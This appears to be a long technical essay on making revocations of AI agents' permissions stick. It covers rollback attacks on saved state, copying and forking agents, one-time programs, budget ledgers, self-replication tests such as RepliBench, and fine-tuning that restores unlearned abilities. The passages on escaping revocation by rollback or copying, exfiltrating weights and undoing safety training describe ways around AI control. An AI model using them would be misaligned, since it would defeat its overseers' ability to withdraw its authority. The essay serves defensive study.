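A write-once fuse is a part of a chip that holds a single bit. The chip can change the bit from 0 to 1 by physically altering the fuse, and no operation can change it back. A row of fuses works as a counter whose value is the number of blown fuses. Makers of phones and games consoles use these counters to stop owners from reinstalling old system software with known flaws. Reinstalling software can't reset the fuses, but a row of 32 can record only 32 steps. That may be enough for major software versions,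 but a company that revokes permissions every day would soon run out of fuses.

A security chip can also make a revocation permanent by destroying a key. If every checkpoint contains the payment token only in encrypted form and the chip holds the only key, erasing the key leaves no usable token in any checkpoint. The method fails if a checkpoint of the sandbox's memory captured the token after the agent decrypted it, or if someone has a backup of the key.

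An append-only record keeps every revocation and adds new ones at the end. To make later changes detectable, each entry can include a summary of all the earlier ones. The summary comes from a hash function, which turns any data into a short number in such a way that nobody can practically find two inputs with the same result. If rₙ is the n-th entry and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then

hₙ = Hash(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ).

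Changing an old entry changes every later summary, so anyone who knows the latest summary can detect the change. However, deleting the most recent entries leaves a shorter record that is still consistent. If the noon revocation was the last entry, a copy of the record from 11:55 passes every internal check. The company therefore has to keep the latest summary, or at least the number of entries, somewhere nobody can reset it, such as in a monotonic counter or with several independent organisations.

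### A crash between counting and saving

The counter and the saved state usually sit on different devices, so the system can't update both at the same instant. If it raises the counter to 8 and crashes before saving the new state, the only saved state is numbered 7. The gateway will reject that state, and since the counter can never go down, the gateway can never restart from its own records.

If the gateway instead saves the new state before advancing the counter, a crash between the two steps leaves states 7 and 8 on disk and the counter at 7. The gateway then accepts the old state, so the revocation is recorded but not in force. An attacker who can cut the power at the right moment could repeat this every time the administrator tries again.

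Agents face much the same dilemma when they act on outside services. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows that sent messages, made payments or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the checkpoint that recorded it. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the action came first, typically by repeating the action, and in 93 when the checkpoint came first, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. The results show that changing the order doesn't remove the problem, but they don't measure how often such failures happen in daily use, because the experimenters caused every interruption.

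A good design must therefore recover the latest state after a genuine crash and still reject older ones. In *Ariadne*, Strackx and Piessens similarly require protected programs either to resume from their last stored state or to stop when they detect tampering.

*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) met this requirement by keeping a summary of the program's history instead of a plain count. The summary is the hash chain given above, with each rₙ standing for a request to the program. It is stored in a small permanent memory on a security chip, where only the protected program can change it. Larger files stay on an ordinary disk, which an attacker may control.

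Applied to the gateway, the design would work as follows. Before noon the disk holds state 7, and the chip holds the matching summary h₇. When the administrator sends the request "revoke", the software first saves the request to disk beside state 7. The gateway next replaces the chip's summary with

h₈ = Hash(h₇ ‖ "revoke").

Only then does it carry out the revocation and produce state 8.

If the machine crashes before state 8 reaches the disk, the gateway can start from state 7 and repeat the last request, which was the revocation. It hashes the old summary together with that request and compares the result with h₈ on the chip. The two match, so the gateway carries out the revocation and recreates the lost state. If an attacker presents state 7 with the request "pay" instead, the hash doesn't match and the gateway refuses. An attacker therefore can't use the crash to escape the revocation,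 because the only request the gateway will accept from state 7 is the one that revokes the permission again.

If the crash comes before the summary changes, state 7 is still current and the permission is still in force. The administrator has not yet received confirmation and should send the request again. An interface that reported success as soon as the request reached the disk would be misleading.

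Parno and colleagues supported the design with a computer-checked proof of 5,816 steps. The proof assumes that the protected program and the code isolating it are correct, and that nobody physically attacks the chip. It also doesn't cover attacks that only stop the program from running. Someone who deletes both state 7 and the saved request can still disable the gateway, but can't restore the old permission.

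Memoir also requires a deterministic program, meaning one that always produces the same result from the same state and request. The program can treat the time as part of the request and draw its random numbers from a generator whose starting value is part of the saved state. Language models are much harder to make deterministic. *ACRFence* notes that tiny rounding differences can change a model's output even when its settings are meant to remove randomness. Memoir's method therefore suits the gateway, which follows fixed rules, better than it suits the agent.

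### Counters on other machines

A counter on one machine depends on that machine's hardware. Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) found in *ROTE* that reinstalling Intel's SGX platform software, or removing the battery that preserves the machine's basic settings, deleted all the SGX counters. A gateway that treated a missing counter as zero, or created a new one to match whatever state it was given, would accept an old state. The gateway should instead treat a missing counter as a fault that a person has to resolve.

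ROTE instead stores each counter on a group of machines. When a protected program updates its state, it raises its counter and sends the new value to the other machines, which store it and confirm. The program saves the new state only after a second round of confirmations. When it restarts, it retrieves the counter from the group and compares the highest value it receives with the number in its saved state.

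The group must be large enough to cope with some machines that are out of reach and others that give false answers. Let u be the largest number that may be unreachable at any time, and f the largest number that an attacker may control. The required size is

n = f + 2u + 1.

An update may miss u of the group's n machines, and a later restart may fail to reach u different ones, so at least n − 2u machines take part in both. This number must be greater than f, the number of machines an attacker may control, so that at least one of them is honest. With one unreachable machine and one under an attacker's control, the group needs four. The update and the restart each reach three, so at least two machines take part in both, and at least one of those reports the correct value.

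Matetic and colleagues show that an attacker must reset every machine in the group to its starting condition to restore an old state. This is much harder than resetting one machine, though perhaps not if a single administrator can reinstall them all. A company gains more protection by placing the machines under separate management than by adding another to the same rack.

ROTE confirms the new counter before it saves the new state. A crash between these steps would leave the saved state one number behind the group, as it would with a counter on a single machine. This order protects a revocation but reduces availability, because the program would refuse a harmless state rather than accept an outdated one. Restarting after such a crash would require an extra recovery step, such as Memoir's replay of the last request.

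### Wear and lost availability

Permanent memory wears out with repeated writes. Parno and colleagues expected the memory on 2011 security chips to last about 100,000 writes, and Matetic and colleagues found that an SGX counter became unusable after 1.05 million. The table shows the resulting lifetimes at different rates of use.

| How often the record changes | Security chip, 100,000 writes | SGX counter, 1.05 million writes |
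|---|---|---|
| Every second | 28 hours | 12 days |
| Every ten seconds | 12 days | 4 months |
| Every minute | 10 weeks | 2 years |
| Ten times a day | 27 years | About 290 years |

Newer hardware may last longer, but the pattern should be similar. Wear matters a great deal if the counter rises at every payment, but hardly at all if it rises only at each revocation, since even ten revocations a day would leave the chip working for decades.

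Some companies will need that stronger protection. Matetic and colleagues give the example of an account with a balance of 300. Its owner sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, then restores the first saved state and has 300 to spend again. The payments agent's total limit of 100 units has the same weakness. If the gateway keeps a running total but the counter rises only at revocations, an old copy of the total will pass the check and let the agent spend beyond its limit. An SGX counter that rose with every payment would wear out in four months at one payment every ten seconds.

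Parno and colleagues reduced the wear by keeping the current summary in a register, a part of the security chip that tolerates frequent changes. A program can only mix new values into this register, and a restart sets it to zero. Before the machine shuts down, a routine copies the summary into permanent memory. The scheme needs two writes to permanent memory each time the machine starts, and Parno and colleagues estimated that the memory would last for more than 136 years.

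The saving introduces a new risk, because the latest summary is lost if the power goes off before the routine runs. A warning bit in permanent memory shows that this has happened, and the program then stops, since the loss could be either an accident or an attempt to erase its history. The machine therefore needs a battery that lasts long enough for the routine to finish.

Storing counters on other machines avoids the wear and can be faster. Raising an SGX counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds, while a ROTE update over a local network added one or two milliseconds. But if more than u machines can't be reached over the network, the program can't confirm the latest value and has to wait or risk using an old state.

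### Errors that need to be undone

A lock that rejects every old state will also reject the only good copy left after a mistake. If a faulty update corrupts the gateway's list of permissions at noon and the counter rises to 8, the lock will reject the correct list from 11:55 as out of date. Memoir's replay may not help, because a request that triggered a bug could trigger it again when replayed.

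*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes Rebound, a system that allows rollbacks but treats them as authorised events. A monitor controls every change to the protected state. Someone must declare a rollback openly, and the monitor checks it against a policy, enters it in a log that reveals tampering, and includes it in the state that follows. In the gateway example, the counter would continue upwards, so the recovered list would become state 9 rather than state 7, with an entry showing who ordered the rollback.

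Giving old contents a new number doesn't by itself keep the noon revocation in force. If the administrator copies the 11:55 list into state 9 unchanged, "pay" is on it again, now with a valid number. The safest course is to keep the record of permissions out of the rollback and restore only the agent's files and notes. If the record of permissions is what broke, the administrator can combine the backup with the log of revocations. Let P be the set of grants in the backup and R the set of grants revoked since then. The gateway should load

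P ∖ R,

which means everything in P that is not in R. Each grant needs its own identifier for this to work, so that revoking the morning's grant doesn't remove a later one for the same action.

If the company has also lost the log, it can set the epoch above any value it could have reached, which cancels all the old grants, and then issue new ones to the agents that still need them. This could take a day of tedious work and delay payments to some suppliers, but nobody would have to remember every revocation since the last backup.

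Correcting a mistaken revocation is easier because it needs no rollback. The administrator can leave the counter at 8 and issue a new grant with that number. The record then shows both the mistake and the correction. Someone must still be authorised to issue the new grant, and a lock can't stop that person from making a bad decision.

### Locks in AI chips

The locks described so far protect records and tokens. A lock could also be built into the chips that run the model, so that withdrawing permission to use the chips would stop the agent whatever tokens it held. Some parts of such a lock, including fuses and start-up checks that accept only software signed by the manufacturer, are already common in computer hardware. These parts control which system software a chip will run, but they do not control whether a particular AI agent may continue.

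Researchers in AI governance have proposed requiring AI chips to have a renewable licence. Each licence would permit a limited amount of computation and carry a number. The chip would accept a licence only if its number was higher than that of the last one used, so the owner couldn't reuse an old licence. To withdraw permission, the issuer would stop providing new licences. This is not a standard feature of today's AI chips.

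Such a lock would work without a network connection, but revocation would be delayed, as it is with a signed token. If a licence covered a month of computation, a revoked operator could continue until the month's allowance ran out. A shorter licence would reduce the delay but increase the risk that a problem at the issuer would stop legitimate work. The chip's owner would also have physical possession of it, perhaps for years, whereas Parno and colleagues assumed that nobody could mount a sophisticated attack on the hardware.

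Letting the licence expire would stop everything on the chip, including work unrelated to the revoked agent, unless the chip could reliably distinguish one model from another. The company could also move the model's weights to a chip without the lock, where the agent would run as before.

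## Copies and forks of an agent

An agent consists mostly of data, which is easy to copy. Moving an agent to a chip without a lock is one example of this wider problem. Suppose someone copies the payments agent at 11:55, and at noon the administrator revokes the original's permission to pay. Unlike after a rollback, the original keeps running without that permission. But there is now a second agent, and whether it can pay depends on what the copy includes.

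### The copying argument

The argument that software can't solve this problem by itself has three premises.

1. Whoever controls a machine can make a complete copy of the software on it, including its saved state.
2. A lock held in software is part of that state.
3. A copy made before the lock closes does not contain the closed lock.

If all three are true, no lock held only in software can bind every copy.

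Complete copying is possible on ordinary computers. *Quantum one-time programs* (2012) adds that computational assumptions, such as the difficulty of breaking a cipher, are not enough to prevent it. Encryption may hide how a program works, but a copy of the encrypted program runs as well as the original. An agent may still be unable to copy itself completely, because it often doesn't control the machine that runs its model. If it reaches the model over a network, it can copy its notes and files but not the weights on the provider's computers.

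Complete copying may also be impossible on a very limited device. *One Time Programs with Limited Memory* (Durnoga, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to limit a program to a single use without special hardware, provided that the device's total memory and the total data that can leak from it both stay below fixed limits. A data centre has far more memory and much faster network connections than such a device.

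Copying an agent also copies the lock on a revoked capability if the lock is a setting in the harness or a line in a configuration file. A revocation recorded at the payment service stays outside the copy, because copying the agent doesn't copy the service. A monotonic counter in a security chip also stays behind when someone copies the disk.

A copy of an agent made at 11:55 can't contain a lock added at noon. A developer could build in a lock earlier, for example by requiring permission from the company's server each time the agent starts, so that the 11:55 copy would contain this check. But whoever runs the copy on their own machine can remove the check or fake the server's reply. They could do the same to a copy made after noon, so having the earlier copy only saves them some work.

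The conclusion therefore applies to locks that the holder of a copy can alter or leave behind. It applies strongly to abilities but weakly to permissions, because only permissions need another system's cooperation.

### One-time programs

A program that should work only once is the clearest test of the argument. *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) defines such a program for a function f. The holder chooses one input x and obtains f(x), but can't efficiently learn anything about f beyond what f(x) reveals. A company could use such a program to let an agent sign only one payment order, which the agent chooses.

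Software alone can't limit a program that computes a function f to a single input. The holder can copy the program before running it, then run the original on x and the copy on y to obtain both f(x) and f(y).

Goldwasser and colleagues solve the problem with a small hypothetical device, a one-time memory. It holds two secret keys, k₀ and k₁, and a bit that starts at 0. When the user asks for one of the keys, the device checks that the bit is 0, sets it to 1 and outputs that key. After that it returns only an error, so the user can never get the other key.

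To make a whole program one-time, Goldwasser and colleagues build on Andrew Yao's method for turning a program into a scrambled circuit. Each bit of the input has two keys, one for 0 and one for 1, and someone with exactly one key for each bit can run the circuit only on the matching input. Each pair of keys is stored in its own one-time memory. To run a program with a three-bit input on 101, the user takes k₁ from the first memory, k₀ from the second and k₁ from the third. The user can still copy the scrambled circuit, but can't get the keys to run any copy on a different input.

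Yao's basic method assumes that people follow the procedure while trying to learn what they can. Goldwasser and colleagues strengthened it to withstand users who cheat. Their version works for any standard program that runs in a reasonable time, provided there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

The hardware only has to protect a single bit from tampering and avoid leaking memory that it has never accessed. Anyone may read the bit, and memory that the device has accessed may leak completely. Goldwasser and colleagues prefer this device to a shielded processor that counts its own runs, because a device that performs no computation gives an attacker less to observe. The bit is the smallest possible lock that cannot be reset, since it can change from 0 to 1 but never back.

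Broadbent, Gharibian and Zhou (2015) point out in *Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* that, without quantum information, hardware that keeps no record of its past use cannot limit a program to one run. Such a device would answer a second request just as it answered the first. Secrecy alone is therefore not enough, and something has to record that the program has already run.

A one-time program also limits use but provides no way to revoke the program. The administrator can't withdraw an unused one remotely, so someone must retrieve the device or the payment service must refuse the signed order. *One-Time Programs* (2022), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, says the devices the theory requires don't exist, and describes an attempt to use hardware already found in phones and cloud services instead.

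### Quantum versions

Another way to escape the first premise is to store the program in a quantum state, because nobody can in general copy an unknown quantum state. Reading the state may also disturb it, so the program might become useless after producing an answer.

This fails for deterministic functions, which always give the same output for the same input. *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the known attack. The user runs the program, notes the output, reverses the computation and starts again with another input. Because the output was certain in advance, noting it hardly disturbs the state.

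Randomised functions can do better. Suppose a program outputs n random bits. Once the user has read them, the earlier state is almost impossible to recover, and another attempt to run the program changes its state by only about 2^(−n/2), or roughly one part in a million for 40 bits. But if all the possible outputs for an input have something in common, such as an even number of 1s, the user can learn that feature for many inputs.

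The latest results extend one-time protection to every quantum functionality, including randomised ones, but in a weaker sense. The user may reverse a run that has revealed nothing and try another input, but a run that has meaningfully disturbed the output blocks later ones. A deterministic function can therefore still run any number of times. The construction by Gupte and colleagues also relies on an idealised black box that everyone can query but nobody can look inside, and without it this guarantee is impossible for some specially contrived functions. They also show that, under a widely used assumption about which problems are hard for quantum computers, no general method can give every randomised function the best protection possible for it.

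Quantum one-time memories also have limits. In *Beyond NISQ Assumptions* (2026), the sender stores random strings in groups of quantum bits, using one of two incompatible encodings for each group. The measurement that reveals one secret message scrambles the strings needed for the other. The protocol assumes that people can query an ideal random function with ordinary inputs but not quantum ones. An earlier scheme, in *Towards Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* (Broadbent, Gharibian and Zhou, 2018), combines quantum states with reusable hardware. The paper proves security only for a number of hardware queries that grows at most linearly, and leaves open whether the scheme is secure against more.

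These results have little bearing on today's agents, whose weights are ordinary data. Even if a company could someday store an agent in a quantum state, it would still have to account for any ordinary copies made earlier.

### What a copy keeps

For a practical revocation, what a copy contains matters more than how many copies exist. The table assumes that the copier could read everything on the machine at 11:55 except the contents of its security chip.

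| Part of the agent | Is it in the copy? | What the noon revocation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, if stored on the machine | Yes | Nothing to the abilities they hold |
| Notes and saved approvals | Yes, as they were at 11:55 | Make the service refuse the approvals |
| Credential that works for any holder | Yes | Make the service refuse it, if the service checks a current record |
| Key inside the security chip | No | Erase the key or make the service refuse it |
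| The payment service's record of who may pay | No | Change it once for every copy |

A bearer credential, such as an API key, works for whoever holds it. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity systems for agents, notes that anyone can replicate a container image (a packaged program), a model checkpoint or an API key indefinitely, with "no cryptographic distinction between the copies". If the payment service accepts an API key as proof of identity, it can't tell the original agent from a copy.

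Theft of bearer credentials is already a common problem. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by using AI tools installed there to search for secrets. It also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), 53% of which relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens.

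Ganesan proposes keeping the keys in secure hardware that won't export them. The agent sends its request to a separate program, the authenticator, which checks that a person has approved this kind of action. The hardware then signs a fresh challenge from the service, along with details of the action. If the signature is valid, the service issues a short-lived token tied to the same key. Someone who copies the token to another machine can't use it without the key. When an agent moves from a laptop to the cloud, it receives a new credential there and the old key stays on the laptop.

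The design also includes a counter to detect cloned keys. Suppose the original and the clone both start at 40. The clone signs a request with the number 41, and the original later does the same. The service detects that the number hasn't risen and revokes the credential. The counter exposes the clone only after both have used the key, and the clone may have made a payment by then. Revoking the credential also cuts off the original, which then needs a new one.

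Hardware keys are less helpful when the copy runs on the same machine. Ganesan's authenticator signs only for processes it launched and their descendants. This check wouldn't stop a copy that the agent starts as its own child process from requesting signatures, because the copy would count as a descendant. Some operating systems also can't reliably establish a process's ancestry, and the threat model leaves out attackers with administrator rights on the machine. Ganesan has not built a full implementation, so the design's benefits remain untested.

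### Dividing a budget between copies

Agents often start other agents for ordinary reasons, such as working on several files at once. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) found in *AuthorityLens* that a new agent can receive the same authority as the agent that started it. They scored participants in coding systems on 599 outcomes, giving full credit for an outcome that a participant could bring about alone and partial credit for one that also needed other participants. In one mode of OpenAI's Codex, the main agent and each agent it started scored 0.764. The result depends on how the developer sets up the new agent. In the default mode of Google's Gemini CLI, the main agent and a general-purpose helper both scored 0.527, but a specialised helper scored 0.115.

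Duplicating a right to read files may be harmless, but duplicating a budget is not. In Zhu and Wang's example, mentioned at the start, an agent with 100 units becomes two agents that can together spend 200. Checking each agent separately would not reveal the problem, because neither exceeds the original limit. If every agent forked this way in each round, ten rounds would produce 1,024 agents with 102,400 units between them.

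Zhu and Wang's remedy is to divide the remaining budget. A ledger outside the agents registers each new version or copy as a "generation", with its own serial number, one parent and a fixed allocation. Let G be the original grant, s the amount that all generations have already spent, and b₁, b₂ and so on the budgets of the active generations. The ledger allows a fork only if

s + b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ G.

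If the payments agent has spent 25 of its 100 units, its two successors can share at most 75, for example 50 for one and 25 for the other. If the first successor forks again, its successors must share whatever remains of its 50. Total spending therefore stays within 100 units however many copies there are.

The ledger retires the original generation and activates its successors in a single step. If these were separate steps, a crash between them could leave the original and its successors all able to pay. The original program can keep running, but only by becoming one of the new generations and receiving a share of the budget.

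Rights without a number attached are harder to divide. One copy might keep the right to read confidential data while another keeps the right to send messages outside the company. Together they could leak the data, even though nobody authorised that combination. Zhu and Wang therefore require the ledger to account for the combined rights of the whole group. In their test implementation, only one active generation at a time can hold each kind of right.

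Someone could also copy the program without registering the copy. To make payments, the copy would have to use an existing generation's identity, and its payments would count against that generation's budget. The total limit would still hold, but the ledger would record the copy's payments under the wrong agent. A hardware-bound key could help distinguish the copy from the original. Zhu and Wang's prototype doesn't authenticate the program that sends a request, and leaves this to whoever deploys the system.

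### Cutting off descendants

Retiring a generation at a fork leaves its successors active. To revoke the authority they inherited, the administrator uses a separate operation called an ancestor cut.

Each generation's record includes its complete ancestry. If Lₚ is the ancestry of parent p, then for a child g

L_g = Lₚ ∪ {g}.

The ledger keeps a set C of cut generations, and nobody can remove an entry from it. A request from g can succeed only if L_g and C share no members.

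Suppose agent A forks into B and C1, and B later forks into D and E. Cutting B stops D and E but not C1, while cutting A stops all of them. The administrator doesn't have to find the machines that run them. If D is offline at the time of the cut, its first request after reconnecting fails. As with revocation along a delegation chain, payments that the service accepted before the cut still stand.

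The ledger accepts a new grant from an independent source only when no generation in the group is active, so a company that wanted to give D such a grant would also have to stop C1. The old cuts stay in force, and the new grant can't exceed the group's permanent ceiling.

### A restored version as a new agent

Zhu and Wang treat a rollback in much the same way as a fork with only one successor. Suppose version 1 of the payments agent spends 30 units and version 2 spends another 20. Version 2 turns out to be faulty, so the company restores the code of version 1. A saved file may say that version 1 has 70 units left, but the ledger ignores it. The restored code becomes generation 3, with version 2 as its parent and at most

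100 − 30 − 20 = 50

units to spend.

Generation 3 also has a new serial number and identity. It needs a fresh authorisation and can't reuse an old approval, a spent budget or a right that an ancestor cut has removed. The company can therefore return to working code quickly without restoring the permissions that the code once had. The scheme also includes independent approval of the successor.

### What the proofs assume

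Zhu and Wang prove, under ten assumptions, that these rules keep the whole group within its limits, that cuts reach every dependent descendant, and that rollback doesn't restore old authority.

| The proofs assume that | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Every protected action passes through a gate that checks the ledger | An agent pays by another route |
| Nobody can forge identities or records | An impostor spends another agent's budget |
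| Nobody can reverse cuts, retirements or recorded spending | An old copy of the ledger restores old rights |
| The ledger has every generation's complete ancestry | A cut misses a descendant |
| The ledger's description of an action keeps all the relevant details | Separate rights combine into a forbidden action |
| Each change to the ledger takes effect completely or not at all | The original and its successors are active together |
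| Evidence for a successor comes from a source it doesn't control | An agent approves its own successor |
| A transfer covers only named successors and the remaining authority | A fork creates new authority |
| The ledger checks for cuts at every action, fork and rollback | A saved permission survives a cut |
| A repeated request returns the first result without a new charge | One payment is charged twice |

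The first assumption, complete mediation, will probably be the hardest for most companies to meet. The proofs also do not cover abilities, which work without passing through a gate.

Zhu and Wang tested the ledger on 32 cases they had prepared, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse. It gave the intended result in every case, with each of two methods of sending it commands. They also compared it with simplified versions of other approaches.

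| Rule | Cases decided as intended |
|---|---|
| Accept an agent while its session is active | 14 of 32 |
| Refuse any agent whose code has changed | 18 of 32 |
| Revoke along the chain of delegation | 23 of 32 |
| Check each new generation against a fixed limit | 29 of 32 |
| Zhu and Wang's full scheme | 32 of 32 |

The fixed limit came close, but it missed the case in which two copies each received the original's authority and two cases of inherited rights. A company that tested agents one at a time could easily overlook these failures. The scores can't be used to rank commercial products, because Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the simplified rules.

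In another test, they stopped the program at 16 points while it was saving a handover from one generation to the next. It recovered to the state before the handover 12 times and to the state after it four times, and never left both generations active. They also attached the ledger to one descendant from each of two public systems for self-modifying agents. In both cases the new generation could act and the old one could not. They did not run either system's full process of open-ended evolution. The 32 decisions and the additional tests check that an implementation follows its rules, but provide no evidence about its performance in deployment.

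### Whether models can copy themselves

So far, a person or an ordinary program has made the copies. A model that could copy itself to a machine outside the company's control would keep its abilities and any bearer credentials it took. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests models for the skills this would require.

The *RepliBench* benchmark for self-replication contains 86 tasks in 20 families, which cover obtaining money and computing power, copying model weights out of a protected system, setting up a copy on other machines, and keeping it running. The original tests of five leading models found no credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many of the steps involved. They could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up a copy that would last.

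Performance has improved since then. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at simplified versions of the early steps (obtaining money and computing power) and worst at setting up copies and maintaining access to the machines that ran them.

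The 60% figure is not the chance that a model could replicate itself in the real world. UK AISI ran the tests in closed environments and, where possible, replaced outside services such as banks and cloud providers with simulations. A real attempt would also have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If there were four steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, the chance of completing all four would be

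0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13,

or about one in eight. Real steps are not independent, a model might be able to try again, and the later steps are harder than the early ones, so this is only an illustration of how success on separate tasks can overstate success at the whole.

UK AISI judged that the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed in replicating themselves in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model trying to do so spontaneously. Neither finding covers the more capable models that developers have released since. The tests are also based on the assumption that a model must first obtain its weights and somewhere to run them. If a developer has already published the weights, the model no longer has to get them out of a protected system, which is the hardest part.

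## Abilities held in a model's weights

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can use every ability they contain without permission from any outside service. To withdraw an ability, someone has to change the weights, replace them or control who can run them.

### Four ways to withdraw an ability

Suppose the developer of the model behind the payments agent no longer wants the model to write fake invoices. The developer could train the model to refuse such requests, or try unlearning, which is training meant to remove the knowledge itself. It could also train a new model and leave the relevant material out of pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Or it could leave the model as it is and block the requests at the interface customers use.

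| Intervention | Where the restriction sits | What would restore the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights, as a tendency to decline | A prompt that gets around the refusal, or a little further training |
| Unlearning | In the weights, as a change to how the model stores or uses the knowledge | Further training, sometimes even on unrelated text |
| Leaving data out of pretraining | In what the new weights never learned | Training on the missing material, or a document that supplies it |
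| Blocking at the interface | In programs on the provider's computers | Running the weights without those programs, or a request they fail to recognise |

A new model trained without the data never gains the ability, so the developer revokes it only by replacing the old model with the new one. Whether the ability stays revoked depends on what happens to the old model.

Leaving data out of training also works better for some abilities than others. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as particular scientific facts, but not for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text. Writing fake invoices is probably closer to a general tendency. A model that can write a genuine invoice already knows nearly everything it needs to write a false one, so the developer would have to rely on refusals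 or on the interface.

Refusal training is easy to undo if someone can alter the weights. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests, examined 21 models with published weights under nine kinds of tampering and found that defences added after pretraining largely failed. It also cites earlier work showing that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps (single adjustments of the weights) of hostile retraining, while outside testers have found resistance to only several hundred. A developer's own figure therefore deserves some caution.

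### Retraining after unlearning

Companies often adapt a finished model to a new job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. Fine-tuning can also bring back an ability that the developer tried to remove.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight unlearning methods to try to remove biological knowledge from a Meta Llama 3 model whose weights consist of 8 billion numbers. This knowledge served as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making weapons. They measured it with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

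The original model scored 70%, and unlearning reduced this to between 24% and 32%. The most effective prompts then raised the scores only to between 27% and 39%, so someone who could only type questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But tampering with the weights or the model's internal activity brought seven of the eight models back to between 57% and 71%. Each fine-tuning run used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the methods, a single step added more than 25 percentage points.

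The exception was TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, whose score rose only from 28% to 36%. However, the TAR model scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of longer answers, compared with 7.8 for the original, and a model that writes this poorly is of little use to the company even if it has lost the unwanted knowledge.

Retraining can restore a suppressed ability even when nobody intends it to. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that tries to suppress everything outside a model's intended use. After a model treated this way was fine-tuned on 400 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, attempts to obtain harmful answers from it succeeded about 40% of the time. The paper concludes that the method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and recommends it only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards. A company that fine-tunes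 its payments model on ordinary customer letters could therefore restore an ability without knowing that anyone had removed it.

### Models that never learned the subject

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed documents containing terms linked to the same biological subject. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities.

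The unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models 34% and 35% on a version of WMDP-Bio that excluded questions other models could answer from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject.

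They do not consider this a high barrier in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand at little extra cost. Good training text may be harder to find, since the WMDP training material and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

Other comparisons also favour leaving data out, though by a smaller margin. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an unlearned model needed 13 million tokens of text on the removed subject to return to the level of an unfiltered model, while a strictly filtered model needed 92 million. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as much retraining as an unlearned one. A model trained with only individual medical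 words and phrases removed, instead of whole documents, needed 13 times as much as the unlearned one.

The most resistant method in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) leaves out medical documents and repeatedly trains the model against some of them during pretraining. The table shows how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
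|---|---|---|
| Leaving out medical documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Leaving out medical words and phrases | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Leaving out documents, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Leaving out documents and training against some of them | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

In the larger model, overcoming the combined method took about 20 times as much retraining as overcoming filtering alone. But every model eventually caught up, and even 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the larger model's pretraining data.

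The difference in measures probably explains much of why a filtered model could recover after 0.1 million tokens here when O'Brien and colleagues' models still resisted after 300 million. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and common phrases, but it needs to know a particular fact to answer a question about it. Even Glarou and Jaggi's own results differ between measures, because their two largest suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than the filtered ones at the end of the longest retraining. Any report that an ability has "returned" therefore needs to include the test used.

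Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, explain why a missing ability can take little training to teach. They trained chess models on games without checks, which are attacks on the king. When these models first faced a check, they ranked the move actually played as the top legal reply in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained with full supervision. The models trained without checks had learned most of what they needed from other positions.

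The same thing happened with facts. Marosi and Antal trained models with 7 billion parameters on text that mentioned countries' capitals, but excluded the capitals from what the models learned to predict. When they later included the capitals, the most advanced versions needed only 1.1% and 1.8% as much training as a new model to reach the same level. The rest of the text had already prepared the model for the correct answers, since teaching one of these versions a false set of capitals took 12 times as much training as teaching it the true ones, compared with only 1.3 times for a new model.

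They also trained a model of the same size on text with almost all documents about the programming language Rust removed. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When they added the Rust documents back, the model closed half the gap with 2.1% of the Rust text that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. After further training equal to 13% of its original training, the share of its Rust programs that would compile rose from 18% to 37%. The unfiltered model was at 41% by then.

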